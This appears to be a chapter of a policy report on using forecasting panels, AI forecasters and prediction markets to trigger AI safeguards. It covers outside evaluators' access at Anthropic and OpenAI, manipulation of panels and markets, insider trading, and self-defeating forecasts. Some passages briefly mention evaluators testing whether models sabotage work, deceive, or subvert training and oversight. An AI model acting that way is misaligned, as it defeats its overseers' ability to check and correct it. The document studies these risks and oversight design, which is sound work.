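Abaluck leaves the trigger level open, though he considers a 10% chance of extinction within a year more than enough for immediate action. He also wants to set a rule in advance for combining the probabilities of different dangers, and suggests using the largest one. That could understate the overall risk. If five independent dangers each have a 1% chance of occurring, the largest probability is 1%, but the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

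### Forecasters made by the companies they judge

Most of the best AI forecasters depend on models from a few developers. All four of AIRO's launch models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, although the rule of one model per family was meant to add variety. Forecasting companies build their own search and reasoning tools, but usually on top of other firms' models. When Metaculus surveyed the makers of independent bots in its spring tournament, the ten highest-placed respondents all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version. A regulator with its own forecasting system could therefore still depend on a company it regulates for the underlying model.

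The company could influence a forecast through how it trains the model, without tampering with the forecast itself. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect published surveys and the choices developers make when training models to behave well.

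Agreement among AI models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately. If the errors of AIRO's four models had a correlation of 0.8, the four models would be equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters. The simulated cyber panels had the same weakness, since their members were all versions of one model. Kauk also found that models released since March 2026 agreed more closely than earlier ones, so adding new models might bring little variety.

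There is no clear sign that leading developers train their models to play down the danger. In Kauk's data, estimates rose from about 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, which are usually more capable. But in AIRO, GPT-6 Astra's forecast for 2050 was five times that of Opus 5, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference comes from training rather than evidence.

Barring a company's models from judging that company would not fully solve the problem. If Anthropic's two models had been excluded from AIRO's launch group, OpenAI's models would have been left to judge Anthropic, and OpenAI could benefit if its rival had to pause. A regulator could ask every model the same short-term questions about every developer and check whether any model was consistently too favourable to its own maker. This would catch a bias that affected short-term forecasts, but not one that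 appeared only in forecasts of catastrophe.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer more independence. A regulator could keep a copy that no company could change or withdraw, not even a developer with interests of its own, such as DeepSeek. The loss of accuracy may be small. In Metaculus's spring comparison of models using the same instructions, GPT-5.1 came first with an average score of 11.3, while DeepSeek's open-weight V3.2 scored 7.2, and their margins of error overlapped. The regulator would have to replace its copy periodically, because a model's background knowledge becomes outdated even if it can search for news.

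## What outside forecasters are allowed to see

Nearly all the forecasters discussed so far, human and AI, work from public information, but much of the best evidence about the next model is inside the company training it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began showing some of that evidence to small teams of outside evaluators. These teams check the companies' tests and arguments, but neither company appears to have given them the power to trigger a safeguard.

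### What a forecaster would need

A forecaster judging how near a capability is would want test results from unreleased models, plans for upcoming training runs, and results from tests run without safeguards, because filters and refusals can hide what a model can do. A forecaster judging how likely harm is would also need to know about recent incidents and which safeguards are actually running. The table shows roughly who could see each of these in 2026, with Anthropic as the main example.

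| Information | Public | Selected reviewers | Company only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from unreleased models | Some, if Anthropic decides that an internal model adds significant risk | Test scores, training measurements, dates when staff got access | Use of the models themselves |
| Training plans | Very little | Data on computing power, some forecasts | How computing power is split between safety and other work |
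| Capability tests, with and without safeguards | Results in Risk Reports, with redactions | Some internal tests | The remaining internal tests |
| Incidents | Those that the company or an investigator publishes | Details relevant to a particular investigation | Staff reports of policy breaches, unless Anthropic publishes them |
| State of safeguards | Descriptions every three to six months | Weaknesses found in on-site exercises | Changes between reports |

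The middle column relies heavily on METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR learned when each model became available to most employees. That date is valuable to a forecaster because a model can help build its successor long before the public knows the first model exists.

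METR could not publish much of what it learned, including the information an outside forecaster would most want: important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Even the state of existing safeguards can be hard for outsiders to see. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in the filters' coverage, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. Anyone estimating during those months how much the filters reduced biological risk would reasonably have assumed that they covered contractors too.

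### When Anthropic must call in reviewers

Anthropic's Risk Reports describe the dangers of its models and explain why the company thinks it can go ahead with them. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must get a full external review of any report that covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the cuts would stop an outside safety researcher from judging whether its conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a group of trustees who elect members of the board) can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

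It is unclear how this rule applies after Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, because the rule refers to a single model and the declaration concerned the company's research as a whole. But another part of the policy lists external review of Risk Reports among the measures due at the threshold, whether or not the reports are redacted. On that reading, the next report needs an external review.

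When Anthropic introduced the conditions for mandatory review in February 2026, Williams and Freund criticised them as narrow. Two months later, the company let the trust request a public or private review of all or part of any Risk Report, regardless of how capable the models are. The trust also approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, both the trust and the board must approve the report.

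Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic says it will avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on continuing to work with it and similar companies.

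Anthropic can cut material from the public report to obey the law, protect intellectual property or privacy, or prevent harm. It must disclose that each cut exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. External reviewers receive a much fuller version, and Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. The risk of a leak is not a sufficient reason to remove more. The reviewers then say publicly whether the cuts seem justified and whether any of them bear on their disagreements with the report. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost, but Anthropic promises not to restrict their criticism in other ways.

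The timing limits how useful a review can be as a warning. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, Anthropic sends it to the board and the trust, and then to reviewers within a week. It asks for public comments within 30 days, but a review can take longer. METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research on November 5, and its conclusions concerned the models of July 15, nearly four months earlier.

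The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They can disagree and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but the policy does not call for them to give a probability, and no safeguard depends on their conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can usually decide as they like regardless of the reports. He also reports a counterargument from Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision, that a report is more likely to be honest and complete if it cannot block a release. If Karnofsky is right, letting outside forecasts trigger safeguards could make a developer less willing to share the information forecasters need. A regulator would then have to make access compulsory.

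### How access works in practice

The terms of access vary even for one evaluator at one company. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, along with other materials. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

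METR had better terms for its longer assessment. It controlled its methods and conclusions, and it could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests for information. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it grants this employee-like access to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know.

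OpenAI has started a similar programme with tighter limits. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, names four outside organisations that will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models try to escape human control. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models subvert their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

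NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, although he thinks the company chose credible assessors. Apollo Research did obtain the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under.

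These pilots should help outsiders judge whether OpenAI's models behave safely and whether its tests can detect unsafe behavior. They are less useful for predicting when a model will be able to help a novice make a pathogen. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to what a forecaster needs, because it measured how fast the company's models were improving.

Both programmes let outsiders see models during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version misses some of the most serious risks, which can arise while a company uses a model internally. Final tests also leave too little time to build many safeguards before release.

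### Does inside information improve forecasts?

No published controlled study appears to compare forecasts about AI made with and without inside information. The few relevant cases suggest that such information can help a great deal on some questions but leaves a lot of uncertainty on others.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet sped up the company's progress by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. A forecaster who had read that addition would probably have given a higher chance that Anthropic would soon declare the threshold met, as it did three months later.

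METR (2026) reviewed the February report and would likely have rejected its conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion partly because of its own later tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in an important field. That evidence came from outside the company, so independent testing and a few months' wait provided some of the assurance that one might expect from inside access.

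Extensive access did not settle how fast Anthropic was progressing. In October, METR's best estimate was about twice the earlier rate, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. A panel with the same evidence could be deeply divided over whether the company had crossed a threshold of exactly 2 times.

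A simple example shows how inside information could change a forecast. Suppose well-calibrated outsiders give a 15% chance that a capability will arrive within a year, and a 20% chance that the developer's confidential test score is high. Seeing the score would move their forecast to 55% if it is high and to 5% otherwise. These figures are consistent with the original forecast, since 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 15%.

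With a 20% trigger, the public forecast never requires action. A forecaster who sees the score would trigger the safeguard whenever it is high, which would give warning of 11 of every 15 capabilities that arrive. The expected improvement in the Brier score is

Gain = average of (q − p)²

where p is the public forecast and q is the informed one, provided both are well calibrated. Here the gain is 0.2 × 0.40² + 0.8 × 0.10² = 0.04, which would lower the average score from 0.1275 to 0.0875. Information that hardly ever changes the forecast has almost no value, however secret it is.

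An experiment could directly measure how much confidential information improves forecasts. The organisers might recruit 60 forecasters and ask them to predict the results of laboratory trials and the scores of future models on fixed tests. They would then give a random half of the group a confidential file from the developer to study, while the other half spent the same amount of time studying public material. Everyone would then forecast again. Any extra improvement in the group with the file would measure the file's value. Comparing a company's employees with outside superforecasters would not isolate this effect, because the two groups also differ in skill and in what they stand to gain.

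A third group could receive only a page of key figures, which would show how much of the benefit remains without the most sensitive material. An independent organiser should choose the questions, since a developer could pick ones where its file didn't help. If the gain were 0.04, as in the example, the test would need about 90 independent questions for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Several developers would have to take part, because a single new model's scores tend to rise or fall together.

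AI forecasters could give an answer sooner. An organiser could give an AI system a developer's records from last year and ask it about events that happened after its training data ended. The system would have to run without internet access. The organiser would then repeat the questions without the records to measure the difference they made.

### A small cleared panel

The most direct way to use inside information would be to let about ten forecasters study it under confidentiality agreements and publish only their probabilities. They would work on the company's premises, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied them with equipment and workspace. This arrangement suits biological risk because publishing detailed test results might show an attacker which steps a model can help with.

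A small group is also less likely to leak. If each member had an independent 1% chance per year of revealing something important, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 10% for ten people and 95% for 300. But confidential material can also leak through the reviewing organisation's computers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models through METR's account, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

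The panel's published forecast can reveal confidential information. If it jumped from 10% to 40% in a week, rivals would guess that the developer had made a breakthrough. Publishing on fixed dates and in broad ranges would reveal less, but the developer would still need to know immediately when the forecast reached the trigger.

A bigger weakness is that outside reviewers depend on the company's goodwill. Halfway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capability research. METR acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised a company's redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. A panel with the power to delay a product would probably face more pressure. To withstand it, the panel would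 need a legal right to the information, funding from outside the company and fixed terms for its members.

The public cannot check a cleared panel's reasoning. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The Forecasting Research Institute's confidential advice to AI companies is also hard to check, because the institute has shared the details mainly with its funders. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that readers may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks readers should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Open evidence also makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

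Anyone can later score a secret panel's forecasts without seeing the evidence, if the panel gives dated probabilities for events with public outcomes. This is an advantage over ordinary reviews, but the scores come too late for the decision that the forecast triggered, and scoring hardly works at all for catastrophes.

### Standard figures for a large panel

The developer could instead publish the same short list of figures every month for hundreds of forecasters to use. The list might include its best internal model's scores on agreed tests with safeguards off, the date most employees gained access to that model, and the share of use that the biological filters cover. OpenAI set a small precedent, which Mowshowitz welcomed, by releasing data on how its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) has changed over time.

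Any figure given to hundreds of people is effectively public, so the list could not contain secrets. This would exclude much of the most informative material, judging by what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. But even a few ordinary numbers could help. One score from inside a developer might have shown the biology panel that AI would match expert virologists years earlier than the panel expected. Information about gaps in safeguards is more dangerous because attackers could use it. A developer might have to close such a gap before publishing it, as Anthropic did with the contractor chats if the filters were back on by August.

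A fixed list would make forecasters less dependent on a company's goodwill, especially if the law required one. Developers already have to give authorities similar information. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly match what California's SB 53 requires every quarter and what companies provide under the EU's code of practice. So a regulator could collect the figures through existing channels, alongside the anonymous forecasts discussed in the EU.

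The public could check every step from the figures to the forecast, but not the figures themselves. Small choices in measurement can matter. For example, METR found that Anthropic's February report had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative. The list would also need regular updates, because Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of its tests, where even a large improvement in ability barely changes the figure.

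### Checking facts for an open panel

In a two-stage design, a few cleared checkers inspect the company's records and publish a limited set of verified statements, and a large open panel then makes the forecasts. The checkers might confirm that an internal model has passed a certain score without safeguards, or that the biological filters do not cover contractors. For Anthropic's August report, they could have told the panel that the company thought a doubling was plausible.

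Short statements lose some information. In the earlier example, suppose the checkers word their statement so cautiously that one time in ten the panel misjudges whether the score is high. When the statement suggests a high score, a well-calibrated panel should forecast about 40% instead of 55%, still well above the 20% trigger. When it suggests a low score, the forecast should be about 6%. The average improvement in the Brier score falls from 0.040 to about 0.021, so the panel keeps roughly half the benefit without seeing the score.

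The method works best for facts that can be stated in a sentence. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment had several plausible interpretations, and METR found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. In such cases the checkers would have to relay a judgement, and the open panel would depend on them almost as much as the public now depends on METR. If two teams of checkers wrote their statements separately, the panel could at least see where their interpretations differed.

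Leaks would be about as likely as with a cleared panel of the same size, and the developer could still obstruct the checkers, though the public could notice the obstruction more easily. The open panel could publish its questions in advance, and the checkers could mark each one as answered, refused by the developer, or impossible to answer safely. A regulator could then rule that if the developer refuses a question, the panel should assume the least favourable plausible answer. This would give the developer a reason to cooperate, but it could also cause false alarms when the developer had a good reason for secrecy.

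The checkers could also record their own forecasts. If they forecast 40% and the open panel forecast 15%, the public would know the hidden evidence mattered without seeing it. The regulator could ask the checkers for a fuller statement and have the open panel forecast again. Until then, the higher figure could justify modest preparations but not a burdensome restriction.

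## Manipulation and forecasts that change their own outcome

Better information helps only if forecasters report what they believe, and many people have a reason to distort a forecast that can delay a valuable product. Even an honest forecast can turn out wrong because it triggers a safeguard that prevents the predicted harm.

### Influencing a panel

Suppose a regulator requires a developer to adopt a safeguard once a panel's median forecast of a serious attack within a year reaches 3%. The eleven members' true estimates are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 12%. The median is 4%, so the developer must adopt the safeguard. If the two members with the highest estimates report 0.1% instead, the median falls to 2% and the developer no longer has to adopt it.

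The developer would gain nothing by influencing the members who already answer 1% or 2%, and the worried members it would have to influence are probably the hardest to persuade. It is easier to leave them off the panel. If the organiser replaces them with two people whose honest forecast is 1%, the median is again 2%.

The median does protect against a single extreme answer. If one of the members who answered 1% reports 100% instead, the median rises only from 4% to 5%, while the mean rises from 4.9% to 13.9%. But using the mean would not have protected the trigger against the two low answers, which would have lowered the mean to 2.9%.

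Whoever picks a panel's members can decide the result without pressuring anyone. Before the laboratory trial with novices, for example, the virologists' median forecast for the AI group would have met a 25% trigger, but the superforecasters' would not have. The person who words the questions has similar power, as the survey on human extinction showed. A developer that supplies the briefing could also mislead the panel with accurate information, by describing six capability tests that its model failed and leaving out one that it passed.

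Funding can influence a panel even if the funder never asks for anything. A research group that hopes for another contract from a developer has a reason to recruit moderate panellists and avoid alarming questions. A regulator could reduce this pressure by funding panels through a levy on all developers and having different organisations select the members, word the questions and brief the panel. Jackson and colleagues treat as unresolved the question of who should build and validate risk models, and argue that it cannot be cleanly separated from the models' technical design.

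Members who know the trigger level may also adjust their answers to influence whether the safeguard is triggered. The median of eleven forecasts reaches 3% exactly when at least six members answer 3% or more, so the panel is in effect voting on the safeguard. A member who believes the probability is 2% but considers that too dangerous can answer 4%, and one who believes it is 5% but considers the safeguard useless can answer 1%. Both may be acting in good faith, but the regulator no longer receives their actual estimates of the probability.

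The regulator could draw the exact trigger at random from a published range, such as 2% to 5%, after the panel has answered. Members could then not calculate the smallest lie that would work, though those who wanted the safeguard would still gain by answering high. Asking members separately whether they support the safeguard would also help, by giving them another way to express that opinion. In a Delphi study, the organiser should keep everyone's first estimates, because one member's exaggeration in the first round can influence honest colleagues in the second.

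### Manipulating a market

In a market, a manipulator has to spend money, and other traders can profit by correcting the price. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this defence in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. They gave each trader partial information about what an asset was worth, and paid some traders extra if its price was high. These traders bid more, but the others adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and the market price remained as accurate as it was without manipulators.

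Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, give a theoretical reason why manipulation might make a prediction market more accurate. Anyone with better information can profit from a manipulator who trades at bad prices, so more people have a reason to become informed. In their model, this works when the other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants.

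In another laboratory experiment, however, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about misleading observers could destroy the information in the price. An AI developer facing an expensive safeguard would be more like those manipulators than like a trader who gets a small bonus for a high price.

The largest field test took place on Manifold, where people trade with play money that they could convert into charitable donations. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They pushed the price up by 5 percentage points in the first group, down by 5 in the second and left the third alone. The gap between the first two groups was therefore about 10 points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and still 5.6 after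 60 days.

Active markets recovered faster. The table shows how much of the price change had disappeared after a week.

| Feature of the market | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the day before the bet | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on the Metaculus platform | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |

Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 0.05 level, and the researchers did not assign these features at random. But the pattern fits their model, in which a false price lasts longer when traders use it to form their own opinions. A second source, such as a Metaculus forecast, makes traders less dependent on the price.

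Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. Shifting a price by 4 percentage points cost them $15.72 on average and never more than $175. Prices again partly reverted, but they still differed between the two groups when the data ended about a week later. The researchers think their results understate the danger, since a real manipulator could trade repeatedly and vary the size of the bets. They did not test very large markets.

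A persistent shift like this could prevent the earlier rule from taking effect. That rule requires a developer to start building filters once a contract's 30-day average price reaches 20 cents. Averaging protects against a brief spike, but not against a change that other traders accept. Suppose the price would be 22 cents without manipulation and the developer pushes it down to 17. If it recovered as slowly as the Manifold prices, it would be about 18.3 cents after a week and 18.6 after a month, so the average for that month would stay below 20.

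The cost would be small. In the market described earlier, where a sponsor put up as much as $190,000, the developer would need about $26,000 to push the price from 22 to 17 cents. The developer would probably get most of that back, because the contracts against the event pay out 78% of the time, so the expected loss is about $830. If other traders restored the price every day and the developer pushed it down again, the expected loss over 30 days would be about $25,000, compared with the $2.7 million a day that a product with annual sales of $1 billion brings in.

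More sponsorship alone cannot close this gap. If a month's delay would cost the developer $80 million, the sponsor would have to risk more than $600 million to make a month of daily manipulation cost as much. Traders who recognise the manipulation are a better protection. A trader who spent $6,200 returning the price to 22 cents could expect a profit of about $830, or 13%.

Traders may hesitate to bet against a developer, however, because it also knows more than they do. A developer's large bet that its next model will fail the trial could be an attempt to avoid a safeguard, or it could reflect disappointing test results. In the 2006 experiment, traders could correct for the manipulators because they knew the direction of the bias. A regulator could similarly help traders by requiring developers and their staff to disclose any trades, or by banning them from trading.

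Suspicion of manipulation can also lead to bad decisions. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found in an experiment that managers made too little use of market prices when manipulators might be present, and chose worse policies as a result. This happened even when nobody was manipulating the price. An automatic trigger would prevent a nervous official from ignoring a sound price, but a developer could still cite suspected manipulation to challenge the decision.

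### Staff who trade on what they know

Employees of AI companies can also trade for ordinary profit. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four of them together made more than $13,000 when the company released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The timing was suspicious, but it does not prove that the traders had inside information.

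OpenAI has dismissed at least one employee over insider bets on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a WIRED report that Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. She said the person had used confidential OpenAI information in connection with outside prediction markets, which company policy forbids. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades.

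The first major criminal case against an employee of a leading AI developer concerned bets on which people would top Google's annual search rankings. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that a Google software engineer made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket using the company's confidential information. Prosecutors charged the engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. Fortune (2026) reported that the engineer allegedly placed new bets as the internal search data changed. Dubach wrote in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the same account had earlier won over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch its Gemini 3.0 model.

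*Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these contracts in the United States, filed a civil complaint on the same day in May 2026. Both cases rest on the theory that an employee who secretly profits from an employer's information is defrauding the employer. This theory may not cover a developer that trades for itself. American commodities law has traditionally let companies trade on their own confidential plans, as an airline does when it buys fuel contracts. Rules against price manipulation would still apply, but the authorities would have to prove the developer's intent.

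Enforcement is also slow. The alleged Google trades ended in December 2025, and the charges became public more than five months later. Tarek Mansour, who runs the exchange Kalshi, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Transparency may deter people who want to keep their winnings, but it is less useful against a developer that only needs the price to stay low for a month.

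A serious argument for allowing insiders to trade is that a ban would keep their warnings out of the market. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets provide a "signal". In the previous section's example, outsiders gave a capability a 15% chance, but anyone who had seen a high confidential test score would have given it 55%. An employee who knew the score could profit by buying at 15 cents, and the buying would push the price past a 20% trigger.

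An employee who profits from inside information in a prediction market does so at other traders' expense. If outsiders expect to lose to insiders, they will trade less, and the price will become easier to manipulate. Staff might also delay a test or a release to win a bet. A regulator could get much of the same information by letting employees submit confidential forecasts and paying them for accuracy. It would then know who was forecasting, and no outside trader would lose money.

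### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Now suppose nobody attempts manipulation, and the chance of a serious attack within a year is 4% without a new safeguard and 1% with it. The regulator imposes the safeguard whenever the forecast reaches 3%.

| Published forecast | Does the regulator act? | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Yes | 1% |
| 1% | No | 4% |

No forecast can be right. Any number from 3% upwards brings in the safeguard and lowers the risk to 1%, and any smaller number leaves the risk at 4%. If r is the risk without the safeguard, s the fraction by which the safeguard reduces it and t the trigger, then no accurate forecast exists when

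r(1 − s) < t ≤ r

If the safeguard cuts the risk by 75% and the trigger is 3%, no forecast can be accurate when the risk without the safeguard is at least 3% but below 12%. At 12% or more, an accurate forecast is possible because the risk stays at or above the trigger even with the safeguard. For example, if the risk without the safeguard is 16%, the panel can correctly forecast 4%.

A panel that forecast what the risk would be without the safeguard would seem to exaggerate. If it forecast a 4% chance of an attack in each of a hundred similar cases, and the safeguard cut that chance to 1%, one attack would follow on average instead of four. Critics would call the panel badly calibrated, even though the safeguard had prevented the other three attacks.

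Forecasters who expect the safeguard will want to report 1%. If six of the eleven panel members do so, the median is 1%, the regulator does nothing and the risk remains 4%. Each of the six would have given a sensible answer to the question of what will happen, but together their answers would have prevented the safeguard they expected.

Economists have studied the same problem in financial markets. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, give the example of a company's board that watches the share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. A moderate price could mean that the chief executive is adequate, or that the chief executive is bad and investors expect the board to find a replacement. The board cannot tell which from the price alone.

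A regulator could misread a harm contract in the same way. A price of 2 cents might mean that the risk is 2% and traders expect no safeguard, or that the risk would be 8% without a safeguard and traders expect one to remove three-quarters of it. The regulator should do nothing in the first case and act in the second.

Bond and colleagues show that a decision-maker can resolve this ambiguity with good information of its own. If the regulator's inspectors had established that the risk without the safeguard was at least 5%, a price of 2 cents could only mean that the risk was 8%. A decision-maker with moderately good information may misread the market and intervene too often or too rarely, and one with poor information cannot carry out the policy it wants. The model assumes that traders collectively know the company's true condition, so even a market with well-informed traders is a poor substitute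 for inspecting a developer.

One of the remedies that Bond and colleagues discuss is a second market on whether the decision-maker will intervene. If R is the price of the harm contract and π is the price of a contract on the safeguard, the risk without the safeguard is roughly

r = R / (1 − sπ)

With R at 2 cents and s at 75%, the estimate is 8% if traders are certain the safeguard will take effect and 2% if they are certain it won't. The regulator still has to know s, and a manipulator can now try to distort two prices.

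The prospect of intervention can also discourage informed traders. *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014) shows that prices can become less informative as a result when a government uses them to decide on corrective action. In the example, a trader who learns that the risk is 8% could buy the harm contract at 2 cents. But if the purchase raises the price enough to trigger the safeguard, the contract is again worth only 2 cents, and the trader earns nothing for a valuable warning.

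### Scoring a forecaster who can change the outcome

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast does not affect the event. Suppose one forecaster's number decides whether the regulator acts, with the same 4% and 1% risks and the same 3% trigger. The expected scores, where lower is better, are:

| Forecast | Resulting risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.0393 |
| Just under 3% | 4% | 0.0385 |
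| 3% | 1% | 0.0103 |
| 4% | 1% | 0.0108 |

The forecaster scores best by reporting exactly 3%, although the resulting risk will be 1%. The forecaster gains by bringing about the safer year, because an unlikely event is easier to forecast. Here the incentive favours caution, but if publishing a high forecast attracted attackers and so raised the risk, the same scoring rule could reward the forecaster for understating the danger.

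*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) covers the general problem of forecasts that change their own outcomes. It calls a forecast a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's beliefs after accounting for the forecast's effects. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. In 948 simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

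For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. But the payments become very uneven, and a forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee the same precision. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that standard rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model of yes-or-no forecasts.

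Changing the trigger may be more practical than changing the score. A fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays accurate after the regulator responds to it, always exists if the risk responds smoothly to the forecast, but a single 3% trigger makes the risk jump. The regulator could instead phase in the safeguard, from none at a forecast of 1% to full strength at 5%. If the safeguard's strength and effect both rose linearly over that range, a forecast of about 2.7% would be accurate, with the safeguard at 43% of full strength. But the regulator would then apply less than half of a safeguard that might be fully justified.

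A lone forecaster could still improve their expected score by reporting 5% and triggering the full safeguard. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this incentive weakens in a market where each trader has little influence, and that prices then settle close to a fixed point. A large panel should have a similar advantage if no member expects to decide the result.

### Testing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to ask forecasters for the risk assuming nobody adds a new safeguard. In the example, the correct answer is then 4% whatever the panel publishes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) develops the mathematics of such forecasts, and Abaluck's AI evaluators would make similar ones.

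These forecasts are hard to score because they assume that the regulator does not add the safeguard. If the median forecast reaches the trigger, the regulator adds it, and nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. Forecasts can be tested only when the median stays below the trigger, so members who help push it above can exaggerate without hurting their scores. The regulator also still has to guard against the bias that affected conditional markets.

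Capability questions largely avoid this problem. If the question is whether a model with its protections switched off would double novices' success in a laboratory, the developer can add filters to the public version without changing the result. Forecasters can then be scored even when their forecast triggers the safeguard. This does not work if the safeguard is a pause in training, which would delay the capability itself.

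Scoring forecasters on intermediate events such as test results, as Abaluck proposes for AI evaluators, gives the organiser regular evidence of their skill, but a good record does not guarantee an honest forecast on the question that triggers a safeguard. A panel member who believes the probability is 4% but reports 0.1% worsens their expected Brier score on that question by only 0.0015. Averaged over 50 questions, the penalty is 0.00003, which is too small to notice.

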